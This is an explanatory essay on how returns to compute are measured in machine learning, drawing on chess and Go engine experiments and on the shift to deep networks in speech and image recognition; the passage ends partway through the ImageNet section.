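# Returns to compute in machine learning, and where deep learning broke from earlier trends

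## What "returns to compute" means and why the unit of measurement matters

In machine learning, "compute" is the amount of calculation, counted in arithmetic operations, and returns to compute are the performance gains a system gets from more of it. These returns bear on how far more spending on computers will improve a given kind of system, and on whether deep learning, the technique behind nearly all present-day AI, broke from the earlier trend in each field. *Performance Trends in AI* (Sarah Constantin, 2017), a survey, put the question about deep learning in its usual form and gave different answers for different fields. Much of the disagreement since then comes from differences in units.

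A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units, with adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units in one layer affect those in the next. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs examples through it, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Researchers compare systems from different years using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

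Training compute builds a model and inference compute runs it. A chess program that looks further ahead before it moves uses more inference compute. To some extent, one kind can replace the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and found that with ten times more training compute, a network could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the inference compute. So we need to specify which kind of compute we are counting when we make a claim about returns. For decades both kinds got exponentially cheaper because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

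### The shapes that returns can take

Returns are linear if performance P is proportional to compute C, or P = kC. Each additional unit of compute then adds the same amount of performance, and doubling compute doubles performance. Returns are sublinear if each additional unit adds less than the one before.

Sublinear returns come in several forms. Under logarithmic returns, P = a + k·log₂C, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount k. Under a power law, P = A·C^α, where α is the scaling exponent, so each doubling multiplies performance by the same factor, 2^α. When α = 1, the power law is linear, and when α = ½, performance grows as the square root of compute. For a quantity that should decrease, such as an error rate E, the exponent is negative, so E = A·C^(−α).

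| Compute | Linear, 10C | Square root, 10√C | Logarithmic, 10 + 10·log₂C | Error rate, falling by a tenth per doubling (α ≈ 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 32.4% |
| 16 | 160 | 40 | 50 | 26.2% |
| 64 | 640 | 80 | 70 | 21.3% |

The square-root column starts level with the logarithmic one, falls behind it in the middle rows and has passed it by the last. Any power law with a positive exponent eventually overtakes a logarithm, so "sublinear" on its own is not very informative. Under logarithmic returns, each new step of the same size takes twice as much additional compute as the last, while under square-root returns the additional compute grows by only a fixed amount per step.

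*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and concludes that linear improvement takes an exponential increase in compute. In the terms above, these are logarithmic returns. The paper contrasts this with the power law that economists usually assume between inputs and outputs. For chess and Go, though, the contrast depends entirely on measuring performance in Elo points.

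### Elo points and odds of winning

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players, gives each player a rating such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If player A stands d points above player B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Divide A's expected score by B's and the odds come out as 10^(d/400). A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Odds of two to one need a lead of 400·log₁₀2, or about 120 points. (Where draws are common, these are odds in points scored and not strictly in games won.)

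Elo points are therefore a logarithmic scale for what Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, call playing strength. The odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. If Elo ratings grow logarithmically with compute C, rising by c points for each tenfold increase, then strength grows as a power law, C^(c/400).

Odds double with each doubling of compute only if each doubling adds about 120 Elo points, so a straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is not enough to show linear returns in odds. At 60 points per doubling, the line is still straight, but odds grow as the square root of compute, and a player needs four times its opponent's compute to be a two-to-one favourite.

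Few measured slopes are that steep. Thompson and colleagues found 242 points per tenfold increase in compute for chess programs and 246 for Go programs. They also quote a planning estimate of 200 from the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Neumann and Gros trained networks on two smaller board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and measured an exponent of 0.55 for both. Hex is the exception, at 500 points per tenfold increase.

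| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Elo per doubling | Exponent for odds | Expected score against half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Deep Blue team's estimate) | 200 | 60 | 0.50 | 59% |
| Chess (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 73 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 74 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Connect Four, Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 151 | 1.25 | 70% |

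The table's chess figures refer to compute used during play, while its figures for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago refer to compute used in training.

Jones sums up the Hex result more loosely, as a two-thirds chance of winning with twice the compute, which would put the exponent at exactly 1. A toy model gives the same chance of winning. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two times in three. Jones suggests that training on Hex may amount to collecting a pool of strategies in proportion to compute, but he regards the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. Neumann and Gros did not find it in the games they studied, and they leave the reason open.

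Straight-line trends in Elo also hold only over a limited range. In Hex, ratings stay flat until training compute passes a minimum, then climb, then level off once play is perfect.

### Accuracy and log error

Classification tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, have a similar problem with units. Suppose one improvement cuts a system's error rate from 20% to 10%, and a later one cuts it from 2% to 1%. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points the first time and only one the second, so progress seems to have nearly stopped. But the average number of tasks per mistake rises from 5 to 10 the first time and from 50 to 100 the second, so progress seems to have sped up sharply. Log error, the negative logarithm of the error rate, shows equal progress in both cases. In base 2, it rises by exactly one unit each time, from 2.32 to 3.32 and from 5.64 to 6.64, because each improvement halved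 the error rate.

The right measure depends on what the system is for. If a person checks every output and fixes the mistakes, accuracy tracks the work saved. If the system has to get fifty steps right in a row, the late improvement matters more because it raises the chance of success from 36% to 61%, while the early one leaves it below 1%. Accuracy is a poor measure of a long trend. It cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten however well the research is going. Constantin first described image recognition as slowing down, then withdrew the remark for this reason.

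If errors follow a power law in compute, log error is a straight line against the *logarithm* of compute, which is easy to misread as linear returns. With the exponent in the last column of the first table, each halving of errors takes nearly a hundred times more compute.

Pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's scale, but the benchmark records only whether that score is above a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold. An exam question that gives no credit for a nearly correct derivation works the same way.

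The choice of metric may not explain every sudden gain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using snapshots of language models taken during training. Besides accuracy, it tracked two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. All three measures improved markedly once pretraining loss, a gauge of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell below a certain level, so changing the metric did not remove the turning point. However, the turning point is defined in terms of loss, and how abrupt it looks against compute depends on how loss falls as compute grows.

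### Time, compute and method

Most graphs of AI progress have calendar years along the bottom. A graph like that mixes progress per unit of compute with growth in the amount of compute, and adds to both whatever better methods achieve at fixed compute. With logarithmic returns the sum is simple:

gain per year = (gain per doubling of compute) × (doublings per year) + (yearly gain from better methods).

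Suppose a game program gains 60 Elo points each time its compute doubles, and its methods don't change. If compute grows by 38% a year, the average that Thompson and colleagues give for chess programs, its rating rises by about 28 points a year. If compute then starts to grow fivefold a year, the rating rises by about 139 points a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research organisation that tracks the industry, gives that growth rate for the training of leading language models since 2020. The trend over time would bend sharply upward even though the returns hadn't changed, and ratings plotted against doublings of compute would still form one straight line. Conversely, a steady trend over time may hide worsening returns if developers keep adding compute at an ever faster rate.

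Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. In the same Epoch AI estimates, chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the fivefold increase comes from higher spending, and budgets can stop growing for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

Compute and method are hard to separate because both improve over time. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, growth in compute would account for about 34 of those points, leaving less than 4 for everything else. But a slope calculated by comparing ratings with compute alone also includes the gains from methods that improved over the same period. A cleaner test is to hold the hardware fixed. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that a modern chess program running on a single personal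 computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. That is hard to reconcile with methods having added only 4 points a year.

Performance at fixed compute can also fall. BP's drilling success rate rose 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, but at constant compute it fell 14 points a year as the easy wells ran out.

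### Jumps in level and changes of slope

A trend can break in two ways. Performance may jump and then continue improving at the old rate, or the rate of improvement may change permanently. The difference matters to forecasters because a jump makes the predicted date of a milestone earlier once, while a faster rate keeps making it earlier.

One way to measure a jump in progress is in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which set the rules for a large study of technological history, gives the example of a measure that stands at 600, has been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The study recorded discontinuities of more than ten years. It treated a faster pace as a new trend only after two surprising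 points in a row, because a single one could equally be a one-time jump.

The size of a leap depends on the unit of measurement, even when the leap is expressed in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a classifier's error rate fell from 20% to 10% over ten years and then to 2.5% in a single year. In accuracy, the old rate was one point a year and the new result adds 7.5 points, so the discontinuity is 6.5 years after subtracting the year that passed, which is too small to record. In log error, the old rate was one halving per decade and the new result is two halvings, so the discontinuity is 19 years. Even a flawless classifier would have gained only ten points, so no improvement measured in accuracy could have been large enough to record.

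A real break may combine a jump with a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of AI capability and judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for earlier models and one for "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no break. These breaks are in capability over time. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, so the breaks do not by themselves establish that a given amount of compute now yields more capability.

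### The objection that no unit is natural

A sceptic could argue further that capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each unit represents the same amount everywhere. Doubling a chess program's odds of winning does not make it twice as good at chess in any other sense, and a benchmark score depends on the choice of questions as much as on the model. Any rescaling that keeps the systems in the same order fits the evidence equally well, and measuring in odds can turn a logarithmic curve into a straight line. On this view, whether returns diminish depends on the unit chosen, and the data cannot determine which unit to use.

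The objection is right about the shape of curves, and it rules out many confident statements about "exponential" or "slowing" progress. But it does not affect comparisons of how much compute two methods need to reach the same performance. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute an old one did, that is true on every scale that keeps results in the same order. Claims about abrupt breaks are also fairly safe. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve or the reverse, but it cannot create or remove a sudden leap or a sharp corner, only change its size. Pass/fail scoring can create leaps where there were none because it does not stretch the scale smoothly. With only a few data points, though, a sharp corner and a gentle curve can be hard to tell apart.

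People also care about some units for their own sake. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times more compute improves a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree, and a farmer worried about frost needs to know that improvement in degrees rather than its logarithm.

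## Chess and Go programs before deep learning, 1970s to 2013

A chess program of the 1970s chose its move by listing every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to a fixed depth, then scoring the final positions with a formula that mostly counted pieces. Working backwards from those scores, it assumed each side would pick its best move and played the move with the best guaranteed result. This method is called minimax search, and the branching set of positions is the game tree. Chess programmers call one move by one side a ply.

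Each extra ply multiplies the work of a chess search by about 35, the number of legal moves in a typical position. A search d plies deep therefore reaches about 35^d final positions, or 1.8 billion at six plies. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of them. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it stops looking at other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, it needs only about 2·35^(d/2) final positions for an even depth d, which is under 86,000 at six plies. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about √35, or 6, instead of 35.

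Search depth grows with the logarithm of compute. At six times the compute for each extra ply, one more ply takes about 2.6 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, programs gain a ply roughly every five years. Exponential growth in hardware therefore gives a steady gain in depth, and a steady gain in Elo if every ply is worth the same number of points.

### Programs playing weaker copies of themselves

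In 1982, Ken Thompson tested how search depth affects playing strength using Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He made copies of Belle that searched to different depths, from three plies to eight, and played 20 games between each pair of copies one ply apart. The copies were otherwise identical, so the scores measured the effect of search depth alone. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking as depth increased. Other programmers ran similar tests over the next two decades, and *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected their results and added a much larger test.

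| Year | Program | What varied | Average Elo gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | Depth, 3–8 plies | 246 per ply | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | Depth, 4–9 plies | 217 per ply | 20 |
| 1988 | TechMate | Thinking time | 156 per doubling | 32 or more |
| 1990 | Hitech | Depth, 4–9 plies | 195 per ply | 16 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | Search speed | 109 per doubling | 50 |
| 1997 | The Turk | Depth, 3–9 plies | 200 per ply | 80 |
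| 2000 | Fritz 6 | Depth, 5–12 plies | 169 per ply, falling to 84 | 1,050 to 3,000 |

At six times the compute per ply, 200 to 250 points per ply comes to about 77 to 97 points per doubling.

The early matches were far too short to show whether the gain from deeper search was shrinking. If the copy that searched deeper scored 16 points out of 20, Heinz's formula would give a 95% range of 62% to 98% for its true scoring rate, or a lead of anywhere from 90 to more than 600 Elo points. Heinz estimated that a test of diminishing returns needs at least 1,000 games per match.

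Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, suspected that the steady gains were misleading. In Othello and checkers, extra plies brought smaller and smaller benefits, while in chess the deeper program kept scoring around 80%. They argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that programs searching nine plies or fewer make too many errors for the effect to show. In a long game between two error-prone players, the slightly better one has many chances to profit from the other's mistakes, so a small improvement in move quality can win most games. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, also attributed the apparently linear gains to peculiarities of chess and chess programs. Heinz thought their case was statistically weak and set out to test the question directly.

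Heinz used Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, and ran 14,650 games between copies whose search depths differed by one ply. The seven-ply copy beat the six-ply copy by 169 Elo points, but the twelve-ply copy beat the eleven-ply copy by only 84. Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found the evidence for diminishing returns stronger than Heinz had claimed. However, the evidence comes from one program and does not establish the shape of the decline.

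Draws account for much of that decline. The deeper copy's share of losses stayed near 11%, while draws rose from 30% of games to 52%. In decisive games, the deeper copy won 5.6 times for every loss at seven plies against six, and 3 times for every loss at twelve against eleven. Its Elo advantage in those games therefore fell from about 300 points to 190, a drop of a little over a third, compared with a half when draws are counted. Some of the flattening among strong chess programs comes from the game itself, because two strong players often draw even when one looks further ahead.

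### Old programs on new machines, new programs on old ones

Self-play tests hold the program fixed and vary the compute. Separating better software from better hardware also requires comparing programs from different years. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed running new engines (chess-playing programs) on old computers and old engines on new ones, and offered prizes for the results. The first test shows how much programmers improved play at the old level of compute. The second also reflects the fact that programmers design new engines for large amounts of compute.

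The LessWrong forum user hippke had already tried the first direction in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Using Stockfish 8, a leading engine of the 2010s without a neural network, hippke arrived at the 1994 date that Thompson, Ge and Manso cite for Kasparov-level play on a home computer. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the work with measured search speeds instead of general processor ratings. This moved the date to 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and hippke warned that matching search speeds to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. The 1994 date is therefore uncertain, but the broader result is safer, since Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips and Stockfish would have needed one ordinary processor. Commercial engines on home computers did not reach that level until about 2006.

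The 2021 test also measured returns to compute over a much wider range than any of the depth experiments. hippke halved Stockfish 8's thinking time twelve times, from 17.5 million positions per move to about 4,300, and estimated the Elo loss at each step. Averaged over four steps at a time, a doubling of compute was worth:

- 225 points between 4,300 and 68,000 positions per move,
- 101 points between 68,000 and 1.1 million,
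- 24 points between 1.1 million and 17.5 million.

Doublings at the slow end gained well over 120 points, the gain at which the odds of winning double with compute, and those at the fast end gained far less. The individual steps are noisy. The final doubling gained 14 points over 100 games, too few to distinguish that from a gain of 50. But all four steps at the fast end were small, and a similar test of another engine, Houdini 3, gave a smoother curve, falling from 303 points per doubling at 2,000 positions per move to 79 at 2 million.

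This makes returns to compute for a fixed chess program worse than logarithmic. The historical trend in Elo stayed fairly straight anyway, which is hard to explain unless better programs kept raising the Elo reached with a given amount of compute while computers got faster.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a then-current version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure. hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times the compute to match the newer one, while good home processors had become only 8 times faster over the same period. With 8 times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points, or 63 per doubling.

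The share of progress that this represents depends on the rating list. The two versions are 379 points apart on a list that includes many engines, but 631 points apart when the Stockfish team tests its versions against each other. hippke concluded that compute explained 30–50% of the progress and algorithms 50–70%. Counting in doublings of compute instead of Elo gives a similar split, with three doublings from hardware and the equivalent of five from software. The result is limited because the games were fast, at 30 seconds or less. Stockfish has also used a small neural network to score positions since version 12, so some of the software gain did not come from the older methods.

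The relative importance of hardware and software also depends on the level of play. Christiano used hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Better software would have cut the compute needed to win that title about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have made the winner's compute more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware matters more for matching 1995 play. Software matters more for reaching the standard of 2015, because no realistic amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to that level.

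### Monte Carlo tree search in Go

Chess-style search did badly at Go, in which two players place stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory. This was partly because a typical position offers around 250 moves, so even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the compute needed by about 16. The lack of a good scoring formula was probably the worse problem. Counting pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead in chess, but all Go stones are alike, and whether a group survives may depend on moves far ahead. Searching deeper helps little if the program cannot judge the positions it reaches. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) describes decades in which the methods that worked for chess and checkers failed at Go.

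Coulom (2006), in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, avoided the scoring formula by having the program play from a given position to the end of the game, making random or nearly random moves for both sides, and record who won. The share of wins over many playouts estimates how good the position is. The estimate improves slowly, because its error shrinks as 1/√N for N playouts. A precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts, according to Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*.

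Giving every move that many playouts would be wasteful. Monte Carlo tree search therefore concentrates on promising moves. A common rule picks the move i with the highest value of

W_i/N_i + c·√(log t / N_i),

where W_i is the number of playouts won after that move, N_i the number tried, t the total over all moves, and c a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has hardly tried. In Coulom's example, 30 playouts split evenly over three moves give ten to each. Under the rule, the best move gets 15 and the others get nine and six. The program applies the same rule to the replies, and to the replies to those, so the tree grows deep along good lines and stays shallow elsewhere. The average result for a position also becomes more reliable, since a growing share of playouts follows the best replies.

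Go programs improved quickly on the small 9×9 board. Coulom's program Crazy Stone won a computer tournament in 2006, and MoGo became the first program to reach dan (master) level on that board (Gelly and Silver, 2011, *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*). In March 2008 MoGo won one of three even 9×9 games against the professional Catalin Taranu. It lost to him on the full board even with a nine-stone head start.

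It is less clear whether the method broke the trend on the full board, where programs improved at a similar pace before and after 2006. Grace (2013) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, meaning that their head start against the same opponent could shrink by one stone each year. In the Ing challenge, a series of matches against strong young players that ran until 2000, programs gained slightly less than a stone a year, with one jump of four stones and three years in a row without progress. On the KGS online server, the program Zen19 gained close to one rank, or about a stone, a year between 2009 and 2013.

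The evidence is weakest in the gap between those records, because programs rarely played rated games before they joined KGS and estimates of their earlier strength are partly guesswork. A jump of two or three stones around 2006 could easily be missing from the records, especially if progress had been slow just before. A jump of ten stones is much less plausible. It would have taken a program from needing 13 stones against a strong amateur to needing only three, and in 2008 MoGo still lost with a nine-stone handicap, though that was a single game against a stronger opponent.

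Monte Carlo tree search gave Go programmers a reliable way to turn compute into strength, since more playouts mean better estimates. Tests of MoGo and another program, Pachi, found gains of about 100 Elo points per doubling of playouts in the middle of the range, with smaller gains as playouts increased. Better methods could replace much of this compute. MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as another program, FatMan, with 1,024.

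### Grace's estimate of hardware and algorithms

Grace's survey covered chess and Go as well as logic puzzles, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, industrial planning problems and machine learning. She gathered ratings, competition results and published records, then subtracted a rough allowance for faster hardware from the total progress. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

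Katja Grace estimates that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for about half of the gain. The most consistent data come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other. The rating of its top program at the end of each year rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by 50 points a year. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated a gain of 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994.

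The hardware share is much less certain. If hardware contributed half of the 50 points a year and computers doubled in speed every two years, each doubling was worth 50 points, close to the informal estimate of 60 that Grace found on forums. But when the Swedish association changed its test computers in 2008, ratings rose by only 120 points on average. The new computers had twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a newer operating system, and after allowing for the other changes, Grace could attribute only 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed. The strong engine Rybka 3 joined the list at the same time, so the jump in the top rating reflects both hardware and software.

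The Belle experiments seem to overstate hardware's contribution. At 200 to 250 points per ply and a ply every five years, hardware alone would have produced 39 to 48 points a year, nearly the whole trend. David Levy and Monty Newborn made a similar calculation for 1978 to 1989, which Grace rejected because it left no room for better software. Belle's points per ply may be too high partly because the experiments used self-play. In hippke's comparison, the gap between Stockfish versions was two-thirds larger in self-tests than on a list of many engines.

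Grace called her report a collection of first glances and acknowledged that it was biased, because people keep records of problems on which progress is easy to measure and often publish them to advertise fast progress. She also had no record of the hardware for many Go programs. Her 50–100% range is best taken as evidence that neither hardware nor algorithms was a minor factor, but it is too rough to use as a rate in a forecast.

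### The trend lines in 2013

| Game | Progress over time | Gain per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 to 50 Elo a year | About 75 to 160 in self-play before 2000; 63 for Stockfish 3 in fast games; 24 for Stockfish 8 at its highest speeds |
| Go | About one stone a year, or very roughly 100 Elo | About 100 in the middle of the range, less at the top |

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity if it exceeds ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so a new chess program would have to be more than 400 to 500 Elo points above the old trend line, and a new Go program more than ten stones above it. The gain per doubling of compute is a stricter test, because a developer can beat the yearly trend just by buying more computers. However, the gains per doubling all refer to inference compute. Programmers wrote most of the knowledge in these engines by hand, whereas a deep-learning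 system acquires its knowledge through training, which uses compute that the old trend lines don't include.

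## Speech and image recognition leave their trends, 2009 to 2017

Deep networks overtook older methods in speech recognition around 2011 and in image recognition in 2012. Both fields already had public test scores from the years when older methods led, so we can compare each jump with earlier progress. The speech scores go back to 1995, but the main image scores start only in 2010, which is why there is much of the disagreement about the size of the image jump.

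### Telephone speech before deep networks

Researchers score a speech recogniser by its word error rate. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a careful human one and counts substitutions S (a wrong word), deletions D (a missing word) and insertions I (a word nobody said). With N words in the human transcript, the error rate is

(S + D + I) / N.

Cambridge University's system had a word error rate of 25.4% in the *NIST March 2000 Hub-5 Benchmark Test Results*, from the US standards agency. It got 15.2% of words wrong, missed 7.7% and added 2.5%. The test combined the Switchboard collection of telephone calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic, with the CallHome collection, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, so their speech is more casual and harder to transcribe.

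The recognisers of that period treated speech as the output of a hidden Markov model. Every word is a string of basic sounds, and every sound passes through a few states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. Every ten milliseconds or so, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, with a known probability for each. The states are hidden because the recogniser has only the audio to go on. To link audio to states, each state had a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves that gives the probability of a particular slice of sound in that state. A separate language model estimated how likely each word was after the previous few. The recogniser then searched for the word sequence W with the highest value of

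p(audio | W) · P(W).

The Gaussian mixtures and the Markov model supply the first factor, and the language model supplies the second.

These systems improved greatly before they stalled. According to ISIP, a university speech-research group, the best error rate on Switchboard was 43% in April 1995, and the best on a second batch of Switchboard calls was about 35% in autumn 1997. Cambridge reached 19.3% on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, and IBM won the 2004 evaluation with 15.2%.

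These figures probably exaggerate the progress, because the calls changed from one evaluation to the next. Dragon Systems, a dictation company, had an error rate of 48.9% in the 1997 evaluation, while its 1998 system scored 30.0% on the calls that NIST used in 2000. Such a steep drop in one year is hard to believe, and the later calls were probably easier. On those same calls, Cambridge's 25.4% was 15% lower than the 1998 Dragon system's error rate, a much more modest gain over two years.

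DARPA, the US military research agency, then funded a large program called EARS. Conversational error rates were still 25–30% when it began, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, and the program aimed to cut them fivefold in five years. Errors would have to fall 27% a year to meet that goal, according to Woodland's *STT Overview* (2004). For a while the teams came fairly close. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reported 22.8% fewer errors than a year earlier. The most accurate system in the 2003 evaluation had an error rate of 20.4%, and IBM had reached 16.1% on the same calls by 2004, according to *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Zweig and colleagues, 2006).

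The record has few results after 2004. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, put the error rate on Switchboard at 14% "just a few years ago", hardly better than IBM's 2004 result on different calls. They also mention that nobody had used the 2002 to 2004 test sets for more than a decade. Some of the plateau may therefore reflect a lack of testing, although a large improvement would probably have shown up somewhere.

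### A network in place of the Gaussian mixtures

Deep learning entered speech recognition by replacing a single component. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes the new design: one deep network takes over from the whole collection of Gaussian mixtures, while the hidden Markov model still handles the order and timing of sounds. The network takes in a short stretch of audio x and gives a probability for every state s, or P(s | x). The Markov model needs the reverse, p(x | s), and Bayes' rule supplies it:

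p(x | s) = P(s | x) · p(x) / P(s).

Since p(x) is the same for every state, the recogniser can ignore it and divide the network's output for each state by how common that state is. The rest of the system can stay the same. The network probably has an advantage because all the states share its layers, so every recording helps to train those layers, whereas each Gaussian mixture learns only from the sounds of its own state.

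*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported the best-known early test of deep networks on conversational speech. On part of the 2003 test calls, the error rate was 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures and 18.5% with a deep network, a reduction of about a third. In an earlier test, the same design had cut errors by 16%.

But 18.5% was not a record, since IBM's 2004 system had reached 16.1% on the full set of 2003 calls, lower than the simple deep-network system achieved on part of them. Seide and colleagues kept both of their systems simple, with a single pass through the audio and no adjustment to the speaker's voice. The 2004 evaluation systems were much more elaborate, and the BBN/LIMSI system took 18 seconds of processing for each second of speech. Because the 2011 experiment changed one component and held the rest of the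 system fixed, it is good evidence of that component's value but poor evidence of a sudden leap in the best available performance.

The records fell once researchers put networks into full-scale systems. These are error rates on the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, so the calls are the same throughout:

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge, Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% |
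| 2015 | IBM, deep networks | 8.0% |
| 2016 | IBM, deep networks | 6.6% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, deep networks | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM, deep networks | 5.5% |

By then, speech recognisers also used neural networks in their language models. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, found that adding neural language models to one of Microsoft's recognisers cut its error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 (2015) used a single network to turn audio directly into letters, or into characters for Mandarin. Its error rate fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training recordings.

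### The claims of human parity

Microsoft claimed to have matched human transcribers on the basis of its 5.8% error rate. To measure human performance, Xiong and colleagues slipped the test calls into the company's ordinary weekly transcription work, where one person transcribes and another corrects. The professionals' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, against 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

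IBM's researchers disputed the result because careful transcribers make fewer errors than that. Saon and colleagues had three transcribers listen to the calls several times and a fourth check the transcripts. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on Switchboard, which records conversations between strangers, and 6.8% on CallHome, which records calls between friends. IBM's own system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so it came close to the best transcriber only on Switchboard. Later in 2017, Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber.

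The Switchboard test also overstates machine accuracy, because 36 of its 40 speakers appear in the training recordings and networks are good at memorising voices. Across all its test sets, IBM's 2017 system had an average error rate of about 8%. "Human level" is also hard to define. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier measurements of human error on the 2003 calls that ranged from 4.1% for extremely careful transcription to 9.6% for quick transcription.

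By 2022 the record word error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) corrected mistakes in the official transcripts and changed the scoring rules, which lowered the record to 2.3%, so nearly half of the measured errors had come from the transcripts and scoring rules. Researchers now mostly compare systems on wider collections of speech. On Hugging Face's leaderboard for English, the top model in mid-2025 averaged about 5.6% over eight test sets, with under 2% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings.

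### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet, released in 2009, is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. From 2010, its creators ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The earlier PASCAL VOC contest had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the ImageNet contest's rules and the results of its first five years.

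The main score was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's guesses, up to five per photograph, matched the official label. Programs were allowed several guesses because each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several objects. If a photograph of a strawberry and an apple was labeled "strawberry", a program could name the apple first and still be correct if it also named the strawberry.

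The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features designed by hand. Their programs measured local patterns of edges and texture, combined the measurements into one long list of numbers, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the list. Only the later stages learned from the training images.

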